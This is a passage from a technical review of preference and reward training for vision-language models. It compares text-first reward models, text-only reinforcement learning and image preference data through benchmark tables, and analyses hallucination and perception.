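The paper's own examples show that helpfulness and accuracy do not always go together. When a user asked for the brand of a blueberry yogurt, the image-only reward model chose the answer "Chobani", while RoVRM chose one that said it could not determine the brand. In another example, a user asked how a film ends. The policy trained with the image-only reward model replied that the ending was not given. The policy trained with RoVRM recognised *Titanic* and described the plot, which Wang and colleagues present as more helpful. But it invented a final scene in which an elderly Rose looks at a painting of Jack, when in the film she says that she has no picture of him.

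### What each phase contributes

Wang and colleagues removed one phase at a time and trained the reward model again. The image-only model is included for comparison.

| Reward model | AMBER hallucination, best-of-8 | LLaVA-Bench, best-of-8 | MM-Instruct, best-of-8 | AMBER hallucination, RL | LLaVA-Bench, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 23.9% | 82.0 | 61.9% | 23.4% | 78.3 |
| Without the text phase | 26.7% | 71.3 | 59.5% | 35.0% | 73.0 |
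| Without the caption phase | 24.9% | 78.0 | 54.8% | 28.2% | 76.1 |
| Images only | 29.0% | 73.6 | 57.7% | 29.1% | 72.8 |

Removing the text phase lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 10.7 points, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence of how much the text matters. But without the text phase, the reward model scored 71.3, below the image-only model's 73.6, even though it had also trained on caption samples. The 10.7-point drop is therefore larger than what text adds to a reward model trained on images. The 8.4-point difference between RoVRM and the image-only model is a better estimate.

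The learning rate is one of a few possible reasons for the low score. Without phase one, the reward model trains at 1e-6 throughout, which may be too slow to turn a VLM into a good judge. The image-only model may have used a higher rate. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues describe a higher rate for the first dataset and a lower one for the next, which would fit this explanation.

The captions could also have done harm. A reward model that starts with captions learns to check answers against an incomplete description, and without the text phase it has not first learned to judge quality more broadly. The reinforcement learning result is consistent with this, since hallucination was 35.0% without the text phase and 29.1% with images alone.

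The 2.3-point difference could be noise because LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions and the ablation has no error bars. On AMBER and MM-Instruct with best-of-8, the model without the text phase did better than the image-only one.

Which phase matters more also depends on the benchmark. On LLaVA-Bench, the text phase helped more than the caption phase. On MM-Instruct, removing the captions lowered the score by 7.1 points, while removing the text lowered it by only 2.4. Without the captions, RoVRM scored below the image-only model on MM-Instruct, which suggests that text preferences do not always carry over well without an intermediate step.

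The order of the data made a large difference. Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on a mix of the text, caption and image data. With best-of-8 sampling, it scored 74.1 on LLaVA-Bench and had a hallucination rate of 31.1% on AMBER, compared with 73.6 and 29.0% for images alone. Reinforcement learning with this reward model gave a hallucination rate of 38.5%, higher than before any training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the right ratio between the datasets is hard to find. Mixing two of the three kinds of data and keeping the third separate gave best-of-8 results in between.

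The source of the text mattered less for best-of-8 than for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with Alpaca, a set of 10,000 text pairs, and still got a LLaVA-Bench score of 80.6 with best-of-8. Helpful, a set of 44,000 pairs about helpfulness, scored 79.3 with best-of-8, but in reinforcement learning it raised hallucination to 32.7% and lowered the MM-Instruct win rate to 47.0%, both worse than with images alone. With UltraFeedback, 20,000 selected samples did better than 40,000. After the text phase, RoVRM needs far fewer image pairs to match the image-only model.

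### Why text helped here but not in fine-tuning

When Zhao and colleagues gave a VLM much better text data during SFT, its scores on image benchmarks did not improve. In RoVRM, training on text before images raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 8.4 points over training on images alone. The most likely explanation is that the text was used differently. In SFT it trained the policy to imitate good answers to text prompts, whereas in RoVRM it trained a reward model that later learned from images. This is an interpretation, because no published experiment seems to have used the same text in both ways on the same VLM.

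Moving from text to images changes the reward model's task less than the policy's. In all three phases, the reward model has to decide which answer follows the request more closely and is more consistent with the information in the prompt. That information comes from a text in the first phase, a caption in the second and an image in the third. A policy that has learned to write good answers from text still has to find the relevant details in an image by itself.

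Best-of-8 sampling also can't strengthen the policy's language prior. A poor judge may choose the answer that mentions the mouse, but only if the VLM has already written it. Reinforcement learning and SFT can strengthen the prior and make the VLM more likely to write such answers.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because RoDPO trains the policy directly on text pairs and still did better on images than ordinary DPO. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' experiment, RoDPO and RoVRM use comparisons, which show what makes an answer worse as well as what makes it better, and they train on images after text instead of at the same time. The reward model trained on mixed data also gained little or nothing from text, so the order may matter more than whether the text trains a reward model or a policy.

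The starting model may matter too, as it probably did in the SFT studies. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an older, weaker model that had more to gain from general preferences than Zhao and colleagues' VLM.

To separate these explanations, a team could use one current VLM and one set of text pairs to train a reward model and a policy on text and then images, and another of each on the same data mixed together. If training on text first produces both a better reward model and a better policy, the order matters. If the reward models gain from the text with either method and the policies do not, the difference depends on whether the text trains a reward model or a policy.

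### Results on newer models

Wang and colleagues found that training the reward model on text first also helped with LLaVA-NeXT, which succeeded the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5 in early 2024 and takes higher-resolution images. With best-of-8 on the 7B version, the AMBER hallucination rate was 52.8% with no reward model, 44.3% with the image-only one and 32.8% with RoVRM. LLaVA-Bench scores, in the same order, were 85.7, 99.1 and 106.1. On the 13B version, adding text improved AMBER by only 3.8 points and LLaVA-Bench by 1.6, although it improved LLaVA-Bench by more than 5 points in reinforcement learning.

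*MSRL* applies the same idea to InternVL3.5, a VLM from 2025. The resulting generative reward model reads both answers, writes an analysis and then names the better one. In the first stage, it learns from 40,000 text comparisons with written explanations, then from reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs, with a reward for naming the right answer. The vision encoder and projector stay frozen. The second stage uses about 20,000 caption samples, and the third uses about 20,000 samples with images or videos.

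The next table gives accuracies on VL-RewardBench. The baseline is a generative reward model trained on the same images and videos but without the text.

| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 56.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 4B, text first | 62.4% | 80.5% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| 8B, baseline | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| 8B, text first | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
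| 8B, text first, without the text stage | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |

The average rose by about 9 points at both model sizes, but the 8B model gained more on general questions (18.2 points) than on hallucination (3.7), while the 4B model gained more on hallucination (15.1) than on general questions (5.8). The explanation that text mainly teaches general judgment fits the 8B model but not the 4B model.

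Removing the text stage from the 8B model's training lowered its score by 7.1 points on average and by 12.7 on general questions. That stage also included the written explanations, so some of the drop may come from the model never learning to reason before it chooses. Removing the caption samples lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

Several of the researchers also worked on RoVRM, so this is not an independent replication. The team measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not use the model to improve a policy's answers, so the evidence that text-first training leads to better answers still comes from LLaVA models.

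As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a test of the three phases on a 2025 or 2026 model. The nearest evidence comes from *BaseReward*, for which Zhang and colleagues trained a separate Qwen2.5-VL-7B reward model on each of several datasets. All of these models were tested on image inputs, including those trained only on text.

| Training data | Type | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | VL-RewardBench, general | Multimodal RewardBench |
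|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | image | 92.4% | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| MMPR | image | 95.5% | 80.0% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback, widest score gaps | text | 62.6% | 56.9% | 68.4% |
| OLMo 2 | text | 57.6% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Tulu 3 | text | 60.4% | 63.4% | 70.1% |

On Multimodal RewardBench, models trained on text-only datasets did as well as those trained on image datasets, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the safety and maths content in the text data. But on hallucination, the text-trained models were about 30 points behind. This supports the approach in RoVRM, which uses text to teach the reward model general judgment and images to teach it to check claims against a picture.

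BaseReward's results don't support a strict text-first order, though. The final model trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets together, about a fifth of them text. It averaged 80.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for the 8B text-first model, and ranked 92.2% of the hallucination pairs correctly. BaseReward used far more image data and a different VLM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing text and images. It does show that mixing can work when image pairs are plentiful, and training in phases may be most useful when they are scarce.

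The image part may not need human preferences either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained scoring heads on captions and used labelled data only to choose which layer of the VLM to read. With a 32B model, the heads matched or beat GPT-4o as a judge. A team could try caption-based comparisons in place of some of the annotated pairs in phase three.

Preference training can also weaken a reward model's visual understanding. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) studies models that judge generated images. Fine-tuning SmolVLM2-2.2B on preference pairs lowered its accuracy on tests of visual understanding from 76.1% to 69.4%, with a largest drop of 16.6 points on a single test. Qwen3-2B had its largest losses in the same categories. Adding another type of training pair raised SmolVLM2's accuracy to 73.6% without reducing its accuracy on preferences.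 RoVRM is trained on text at a high learning rate before it is trained on any images, so it could lose visual ability in a similar way, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

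## Text-only reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A program can check the answer to a maths or coding problem, so text can also supply a reward without preference pairs or a reward model. Several teams have trained vision-language models this way on text problems alone and then tested them on images. Their results show how well training with a text reward transfers to images. But the reward measures only correctness, not whether an answer is helpful or honest, so these experiments are at best indirect evidence about preference training.

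### How a rule scores an answer

Mistral describes its scoring rules in *Magistral* (2025), a report on two reasoning models. An answer that breaks the required layout gets 0. One that follows it gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if it is correct. For maths, a program extracts the final result and compares it with the reference, accepting equivalent expressions. For code, it runs 20 tests with limits on time and memory. Smaller adjustments penalise answers that approach the maximum length and reward the model for reasoning in the user's language.

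The reward then enters an algorithm called GRPO. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/G) · Σⱼ rⱼ, for j = 1 … G

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to an algebra problem and gets two right. Each correct answer receives a reward of 1.0 and each wrong one 0.1, so the average reward is 0.325. Subtracting this average gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.675 and each wrong one −0.225.

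If all eight answers to a problem are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Mistral therefore filtered out problems that were too easy or too hard. This filtering and checks on format cut 699,000 maths problems to 38,000. Mistral then added 35,000 coding problems.

The rule gives a clear explanation and a barely readable one the same reward if both end with the right number. It also discourages admissions of doubt. Under Mistral's scheme, a correctly formatted "I don't know" earns 0.1, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.145 on average. Training only on this reward therefore encourages guessing, which honesty pairs discourage.

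Mistral checked one behaviour closer to helpfulness, instruction following. On IFEval, a text benchmark, the larger model scored 86.8 before the training and 87.4 after it. The reward did no visible harm to instruction following, but the test doesn't cover instructions about images.

### Gains on exam-style image questions

Both of Mistral's starting models can read images. After reinforcement learning on text alone, the score on MMMU rose by 5 points to 70%. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version, the score rose by 4.4 points to 57.9% in the standard setting and by 12 points to 52.1% in the vision setting, which puts the text of the question inside the image. Mistral notes that one might expect performance on images to fall, because this training gives the vision encoder no training signal.

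Scores on most image benchmarks did not fall. The largest gains were on science questions that require reasoning in words, though the model also used its longer reasoning on other kinds of question. Mistral doesn't name the model when it discusses these gains. The image gains are much smaller than those on text, where the larger model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 26.8% to 73.6%.

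In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft found a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first trained it using SFT on 114,000 text examples with worked reasoning on maths, coding and science, then using GRPO on 57,000 maths problems. The SFT stage took 8 hours on 8 GPUs, and the GRPO stage took about 56 hours on 32 GPUs.

SFT and reinforcement learning each improved the model's performance on images. On MMMU-Pro, the starting model scored 38.3%, SFT alone raised the score to 40.4%, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 40.6%, and the two together raised it to 42.5%. On three of four image benchmarks, the final model also beat models of similar size whose reasoning training used images.

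Some of these questions can be answered without the image, so the team tested both models with the images hidden and removed the questions they consistently solved that way. X-Reasoner still did better on the rest. The last column below estimates how many of its additional correct answers came from the remaining questions, assuming the team scored answers the same way in both comparisons.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions left | Gain on those questions | Share of the additional correct answers |
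|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 53.0% | 56.4% | 592 of 900 | 2.1 points | about 41% |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7% | 43.0% | 1,471 of 1,730 | 3.0 points | about 59% |
| MathVista | 62.8% | 69.0% | 743 of 1,000 | 2.7 points | about 32% |
| MathVision | 25.0% | 29.6% | 2,592 of 3,040 | 3.2 points | about 59% |

On this estimate, 40% to 70% of the improvement comes from questions that the models could often solve from the words alone. The rest is a real gain on images, but it doesn't show that the model sees better. A question may require both reading a value from a chart and calculating with it, so better calculation alone would raise the score.

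Liu and colleagues tested mainly maths and multiple-choice questions. They say they did not test open-ended answers, dialogue or instruction following, the areas where preference data matters most.

Other methods transfer reasoning from a text model to a VLM. In *VOLD*, Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on text problems while a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, guided its wrong answers word by word. They report better results on image benchmarks than with GRPO alone, provided that the VLM had first learned to imitate the text model's reasoning. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) isolated the weight changes that reinforcement learning had made in a text model and added the strongest of these to the language part of a VLM, without training the VLM itself. In 12 of 15 comparisons, this beat adding all the changes.

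### When the model must read the image exactly

A controlled experiment in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a much less encouraging result. The paper introduced ComPABench, a benchmark that presents the same task either in words or as an image. In the shape-area task, the model adds up the areas of several shapes with labelled dimensions. In the grid-position task, it finds the shape closest to a target shape and gives that shape's grid cell. The text version lists the shapes with their dimensions or positions, and the image version draws them.

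The team trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 examples of each task and tested them on 500. These are the accuracies on grid position:

| Model | Text SFT, tested on text | Text SFT, tested on images | Text-only RL, tested on images | Image RL, tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 99.2% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 49.6% |
| 7B | 99.8% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 83.2% |

After text-only SFT, the models solved the written task almost perfectly but failed at the same task with pictures. Text-only reinforcement learning was barely better than no training. The grids range from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10. If all sizes are equally common, a randomly chosen cell would be right about 4% of the time, so the text-trained models were close to guessing.

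The shape-area results are harder to interpret. After text-only SFT, the models scored 13% (3B) and 16.2% (7B) with images. In a passage comparing reinforcement learning with SFT, Li and colleagues say that reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's accuracy from 20.8% to 28.0%, but they don't explain there where the 20.8% comes from, and it isn't the SFT score. It may be the untrained model's score, in which case reinforcement learning added 7.2 points and text-only SFT lowered accuracy by 4.6. Measured against SFT, the gain would be 11.8 points, though the model still got most of the image questions wrong.

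A simple approximation helps to reconcile these results with Mistral's. Let p be the chance that the model reads everything it needs from the image, and q the chance that it reasons correctly once it has done so. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

accuracy ≈ p · q

Text-only training mainly raises q, the chance that a model answers correctly once it has read the image well enough. If a model reads an exam diagram well enough 80% of the time, raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 increases its accuracy from 48% to 56%. On a grid that it reads correctly only 5% of the time, raising q from 0.8 to 1 increases accuracy from 4% to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why better reasoning could produce a clear gain on one benchmark and almost none on another.

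The grid-position task is particularly sensitive to perception errors because one misread position can change the answer. If a model places each of six shapes correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right in fewer than 5% of images. An exam question about a biology diagram may require reading only one label, and the answer choices can help the model notice a misreading.

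Model size may also matter. Mistral's smaller model has 24 billion parameters, several times as many as the Qwen models, and larger models may read images more reliably. But after text-only training, the 7B Qwen model did no better than the 3B one on grid position until both trained on images. The amount and variety of training also differ, since Li and colleagues used a few thousand synthetic examples in a single pass. They acknowledge that their tasks may not capture the complexity of real images.

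*Gym-V* (2026) provides separate evidence that reading the image can be the limiting step. It compares agents trained on puzzles and games using only images with agents that also received written descriptions of those images. The descriptions improved learning in all four tasks. On finding the longest path, the agent with only images made little progress, while the one with descriptions quickly came close to the best possible score.

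### Training on text first, then on images

Training with text rewards first can still help a model that later trains on images. In ComPABench, the 3B model reached 49.6% on grid position after reinforcement learning on images alone, and 64.4% when it trained on text first. For SFT, the text stage made little difference and lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 91.8% to 89.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning gains more because the model has to discover how to reason given only the final answers, whereas SFT examples already contain the reasoning.

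In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a similar sequence on more varied questions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with PPO on 40,000 text maths problems, with a rule-based reward for format and correctness. For comparison, they trained another copy on 65,000 image problems with checkable answers. They then continued training the text-trained copy on those image problems.

| Training | Two text benchmarks, average | OlympiadBench | MathVision | MathVerse | MM-Star | MathVista | Five image benchmarks, average |
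|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 34.6 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 36.1 |
| Images only | 44.5 | 11.8 | 24.7 | 38.5 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 39.6 |
| Text only | 51.1 | 15.6 | 25.8 | 38.8 | 55.2 | 61.4 | 39.4 |
| Text, then images | 51.4 | 15.6 | 26.4 | 41.6 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 41.0 |

The five scores for image-only training average 39.59, slightly ahead of text-only training, although the paper gives this image average as 38.71, which would put it behind. The two were about equal overall but helped with different things. Text-only training helped more on OlympiadBench, which requires long reasoning, while image-only training helped more on MM-Star and MathVista, which test broader visual understanding. Doing both in sequence gave the best average, but it also trained the model for longer than either stage alone.

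MathVerse reveals a cost. It presents the same problems in several versions, from one that puts most of the information in the text to one that puts the whole problem in the image:

| Training | Most information in the text | Everything in the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 28.4% |
| Text only | 48.2% | 25.0% |
| Geometry images only | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| Text, then geometry images | 51.0% | 36.7% |

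Text-only training raised the model's score on the text-heavy version by 5.1 points and lowered it on the image-only version by 3.4. Zhang and colleagues think the training may have weakened the model's perception. By contrast, Mistral's model gained 12 points on the vision setting of MMMU-Pro, which also puts the question inside the image. A larger model that already reads such questions well could benefit from better reasoning, whereas a 3B model may lose more from misreading them.

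After the text stage, training on 15,000 geometry problems with images raised the image-only score to 36.7%. Training on the same problems without the text stage left the score slightly below its starting point. Text and image training complemented each other, much as they did for reward models trained on preferences.

One possible reason is that a model trained only on easy image questions gets little practice at reasoning. During image-only training, the model's answers shrank from about 150 tokens to under 80, because it learned to name what it saw and give a result. During text-only training, answers grew from about 600 tokens to over 800. The model trained on text and then on images settled at 200 to 250 tokens. Long reasoning also has risks, however.

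### Longer reasoning and hallucination

Rewarding only the final answer tends to make a model write more before it answers. Mistral found that the reward rose with the logarithm of the output's length, and considers longer output the main source of the improvement. In a VLM, each additional sentence is another place where the model can describe something that isn't in the image and then reason from it.

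In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, using five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. Every reasoning model hallucinated more than its base model, at both 3B and 7B. On four perception benchmarks, the base models did best, models trained with reinforcement learning alone came next, and those trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning did worst.

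This is a concern for text-only recipes such as X-Reasoner's, which use both stages, but it isn't a direct test of them because many of the eight models trained on images. A later comparison lists a 3B model as LLM-R1, with the same amounts of data as *LMM-R1* (65,000 perception examples and 40,000 reasoning examples). Its perception accuracy was 48.7%, the lowest of three 3B models, although the other two were only 1.9 and 4.1 points higher.

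Liu and colleagues also changed the length of the reasoning without retraining the models. They computed the difference between a model's activations in long and short reasoning, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. Accuracy usually rose with length and then fell. The best length was relatively long on MathVista and short or moderate on MMHal-Bench. Removing the reasoning entirely was worse on both kinds of task, so shorter was not always better.

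Long reasoning may weaken grounding by reducing the model's attention to the image. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models give less attention to image tokens than their base models do, and that longer reasoning reduces it further. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports the same shift, and *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) finds that attention to the image is weaker and more scattered for hallucinated words than for grounded ones. Attention is indirect evidence, because a model can attend to the right region and still misread it.

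Errors in the reasoning also spread to the answer. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, reasoning without hallucinations almost always led to an answer without them, while hallucinated reasoning made a hallucinated answer more likely. *HopChain* (2026) reports that perception errors are the most common failures in long reasoning about images. The text after such an error can still be coherent, so the mistake is hard to spot from the text. If a model reasoning about the desk photograph wrongly writes early on that there is a mouse beside the laptop, a later count of the objects will be wrong even if the addition is right.

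Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase hallucination. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained three VLMs on 47,000 image questions and tested them on HallusionBench, which uses yes-or-no questions designed to expose hallucination. When only the final answer was rewarded, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 66.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 71.9% to 74.3% for Mimo-VL-7B. The 3B Qwen model rose from 27.1% to 67.4%, but it started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the scoring was stricter than plain accuracy or many of the original answers were unusable, so the 40-point gain probably overstates the improvement in perception. All three models trained with images, which could explain why grounding improved.

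None of the main tests of *Magistral*, *X-Reasoner* and *LMM-R1* measures hallucination directly. The drop on the image-only version of MathVerse is the closest sign of harm from text-only rewards, and it comes from one small model.

### Rewards that check perception

A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model read the image correctly or guessed. Newer methods therefore add a training signal for perception. In Vision-SR1, the model first writes a description of the image that should contain everything the question needs, then reasons and answers. The same model also tries to answer from its description alone, without the image, and earns a second reward if it succeeds. This extra step added roughly 20% to the training time of a 7B model.

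The second reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on HallusionBench from 66.6% to 68.9% and its average over seven benchmarks from 50.7% to 52.2%. Li and colleagues also measured how often the model answered correctly after an inadequate description, which suggests that it relied on the words. For the 7B model, they report an average of 9.8% with the second reward and 10.1% without it. But their seven individual figures average about 8.7% in both cases, so there is no clear evidence that this model relied less on such shortcuts. The 3B figures show a small improvement.

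ComPABench includes a similar method, which makes the model describe the image before reasoning and also rewards correct intermediate steps. On a task that combines shape areas with grid positions, the method raised the 7B model's accuracy from 31.2% to 52.8%. Writing the description helped most on shape area alone, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 87.4%, while the intermediate rewards helped more on the combined task.

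Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, adjust the reward for individual words instead. They measure how much each word's prediction depends on the image by hiding 60% of it:

S = Σ P(w) · log [ P(w) / P′(w) ], summed over all possible next words w

Here P is the model's prediction with the full image and P′ is its prediction with the damaged one. The sum is similar to the average image gain described earlier, but uses a partly hidden image instead of no image. The method also measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. It compares both values with those for the same word in correct answers to the question, and reduces the reward for words whose values differ strongly.

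To find out whether such words matter, Zhang and Liao collected 12,800 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 100 questions. In the wrong answers, 7.64% of words deviated strongly from the pattern in the correct ones. Annotators examined 200 of these and classed 68.5% as perception errors and 18.8% as reasoning errors. The wrong answers were also longer, averaging 547 tokens compared with 418, but this may be because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

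All of these signals require images during training, so a text-only dataset can't provide them. Training with images also has limits. *GRIT* (2026) finds that earlier reinforcement learning methods did little for questions about images full of text, even when they improved general visual reasoning. In *BabyVision* (2026), reinforcement learning with checkable answers raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy on basic visual tasks by 4.8 points. The gain was smaller for visual tracking, which is hard to put into words, so longer written reasoning helps little.

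## How many image preference pairs are still needed

A reward that checks how well a model interprets images needs image data, so a team that starts from text still has to decide how many image pairs to collect. The most direct evidence comes from RoVRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on text, then captions, then images. They varied the number of image pairs from 0 to 40,000 and tested each resulting reward model in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. With 5,000 image pairs, RoVRM performed about as well as a reward model trained only on images with 83,000 pairs. With no image pairs, the results were worse, especially in reinforcement learning.

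### What the 5,000 pairs include

The caption-substituted pairs in RoVRM's second phase also need preference labels. If the captions in the 5,000-pair run came from those same 5,000 pairs, the run needed 5,000 labels. If they came from the full set, the reward model also learned from labels on many thousands of other image questions, and the saving is much smaller than it would appear from the 6% figure.

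Wang and colleagues write that for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs they used the entire dataset and skipped the selection of caption samples. The captions probably came from the same small set, though the paper doesn't say so outright. RoVRM normally selects 10,000 caption samples, so there would be nothing to select with 10,000 pairs or fewer, which are exactly the sizes where they skipped selection. If so, the run with zero image pairs had nothing to caption, and its poor results reflect the loss of both the caption phase and the image phase.

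The image-only reward model is also a fairly weak baseline. With all its image data, RoVRM beat it by 8.4 points on LLaVA-Bench. If the version trained on 5,000 image pairs only about matched the image-only model, the remaining pairs added about 8 points.

How close it was is hard to tell, because Wang and colleagues show the results as curves without listing the values. One of the two benchmarks, MMHal-Bench, has only 96 questions. For two models that each hallucinate on about half of them, the standard error of the difference is roughly

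√(2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / 96) = 0.072

or 7 points. That treats the two sets of answers as independent, and using the same questions for both models makes the true figure somewhat smaller. Wang and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, which reduces the noise from training and sampling but adds no questions. The whole gap between the image-only reward model and RoVRM on this measure was 7.3 points, so "about as well" could hide a difference of several points in either direction.

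### More pairs helped helpfulness more than hallucination

A small set of image preference pairs can help a lot even without text training. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on three public sets of such pairs, first in full and then on random samples of 5,000. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranks answers from 12 models; in POVID, it inserts mistakes into correct answers; and in RLHF-V, people correct the mistakes in a model's answers.

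The hallucination column below is a score from a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge can see the image, and higher is better.

| Image pairs | LLaVA-Bench | Hallucination score | Coverage | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 2.75 | 68.1% | 43.9 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 83.1 | 3.00 | 68.0% | 43.2 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 90.6 | 2.99 | 66.7% | 43.9 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 81.9 | 2.93 | 71.8% | 43.4 |
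| POVID, 17,000 | 78.1 | 3.07 | 73.5% | 40.6 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 72.1 | 3.35 | 64.7% | 39.7 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 70.6 | 3.26 | 64.3% | 37.2 |

Using 80,000 VLFeedback pairs, sixteen times as many, raised the LLaVA-Bench score by another 7.5 points but did not change the hallucination score. On hallucination, 5,000 RLHF-V pairs did better than the 80,000 VLFeedback pairs, so the kind of pair mattered more than the number. RLHF-V also lowered coverage and helpfulness, which suggests that the model partly learned to say less.

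The image-only reward model might also have done nearly as well on MMHal-Bench with 5,000 pairs as with 83,000, in which case the text phase would explain less of the RoVRM result. Training an image-only reward model on the same 5,000 pairs would settle the question.

The table is encouraging for a team with plenty of text data, because adding image pairs mainly improved helpfulness, which is also what models learn best from text pairs. Amirloo and colleagues used no text-only pairs, though, so they did not test whether text could replace the other 75,000 VLFeedback pairs.

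### Why reinforcement learning suffers most without image pairs

Best-of-n sampling can move the answers only a limited distance from those of the original policy, however bad the reward model is. Imagine ranking every answer the policy could write by its reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers lands at position u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

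KL = ∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n, for u from 0 to 1

For n = 8, this limit is 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.20 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The drift is smaller if some answers have equal scores. Even with 32 answers, the most Wang and colleagues tried, the limit is only 2.50 nats.

Suppose the policy mentions a mouse that isn't there in 1% of its descriptions of a desk, and a reward model that can't see the image always prefers those descriptions. Best-of-8 returns such a description whenever one appears among the eight answers, so the user would see the mouse in only 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of answers, up from 1%.

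Reinforcement learning could raise the same answer's probability to nearly 100%. Its penalty on drift discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out. With β = 0.1, each nat of drift subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so a mistake that raises the reward by 1 can offset the penalty for up to 10 nats. Wang and colleagues ran up to 15,000 gradient steps, which gave the policy many chances to find such mistakes. They also sampled their best-of-8 answers at a low temperature of 0.2, which tends to produce similar answers and leaves a poor judge little to choose between.

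This explanation of the RoVRM result is unconfirmed, because Wang and colleagues did not report how far each policy drifted. A direct test would be to stop reinforcement learning at 1.2 nats and see whether the gap to best-of-8 disappears.

Amirloo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they ran reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on POVID, the policy's answers collapsed. Training was stable only with a reward model trained on VLFeedback, which is larger and more varied. Even then, benchmark results were better for policies with a stronger drift penalty, but not for those that reached a higher reward. Neither reinforcement learning algorithm they tried reliably beat DPO.

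### The case for much more image data

Zhao and colleagues, whose better text data had not improved image scores, got large gains from better image data. They built OmniAlign-V, a set of about 205,000 SFT examples that pair open-ended questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and posters with mostly long answers. They added it to the 738,000 image examples they already had and left out all text-only data.

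Each cell below shows the score without and then with OmniAlign-V. For WildVision and MM-AlignBench, the score is how often a GPT-4o judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer from another model. The team wrote the 252 questions in MM-AlignBench.

| Model | MM-AlignBench | WildVision | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B, LLaVA design | 3.6 → 50.0 | 18.4 → 28.2 | 41.2 → 43.5 |
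| InternLM2.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT design | 20.6 → 57.1 | 23.4 → 29.6 | 41.8 → 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, LLaVA-NeXT design | 26.6 → 62.3 | 25.2 → 40.2 | 47.7 → 56.9 |

The image data raised the first model's WildVision score by 9.8 points, whereas the better text data had lowered it slightly. The MM-AlignBench gains probably overstate the benefit, because the team chose the benchmark's images with the same filter and from some of the same sources as the training data, and used GPT-4o to write questions for both. WildVision comes from another team, so its gains of 6 to 15 points are a more reliable guide to the benefit.

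Those 205,000 examples are good answers to imitate, so the number isn't comparable with RoVRM's 5,000 preference pairs. It also overstates what was needed, because some of the data contributed far more than the rest. Zhao and colleagues added the parts one after another to the 7B model with the LLaVA-NeXT design:

| Data added | Examples | MM-AlignBench after adding it | WildVision after adding it |
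|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20.6 | 23.4 |
| Knowledge, inference and image details | 111,000 | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| Questions with extra instructions | 38,000 | 36.5 | 26.2 |
| Creative tasks | 10,000 | 43.7 | 26.6 |
| Charts, diagrams and posters | 44,000 | 57.1 | 29.6 |

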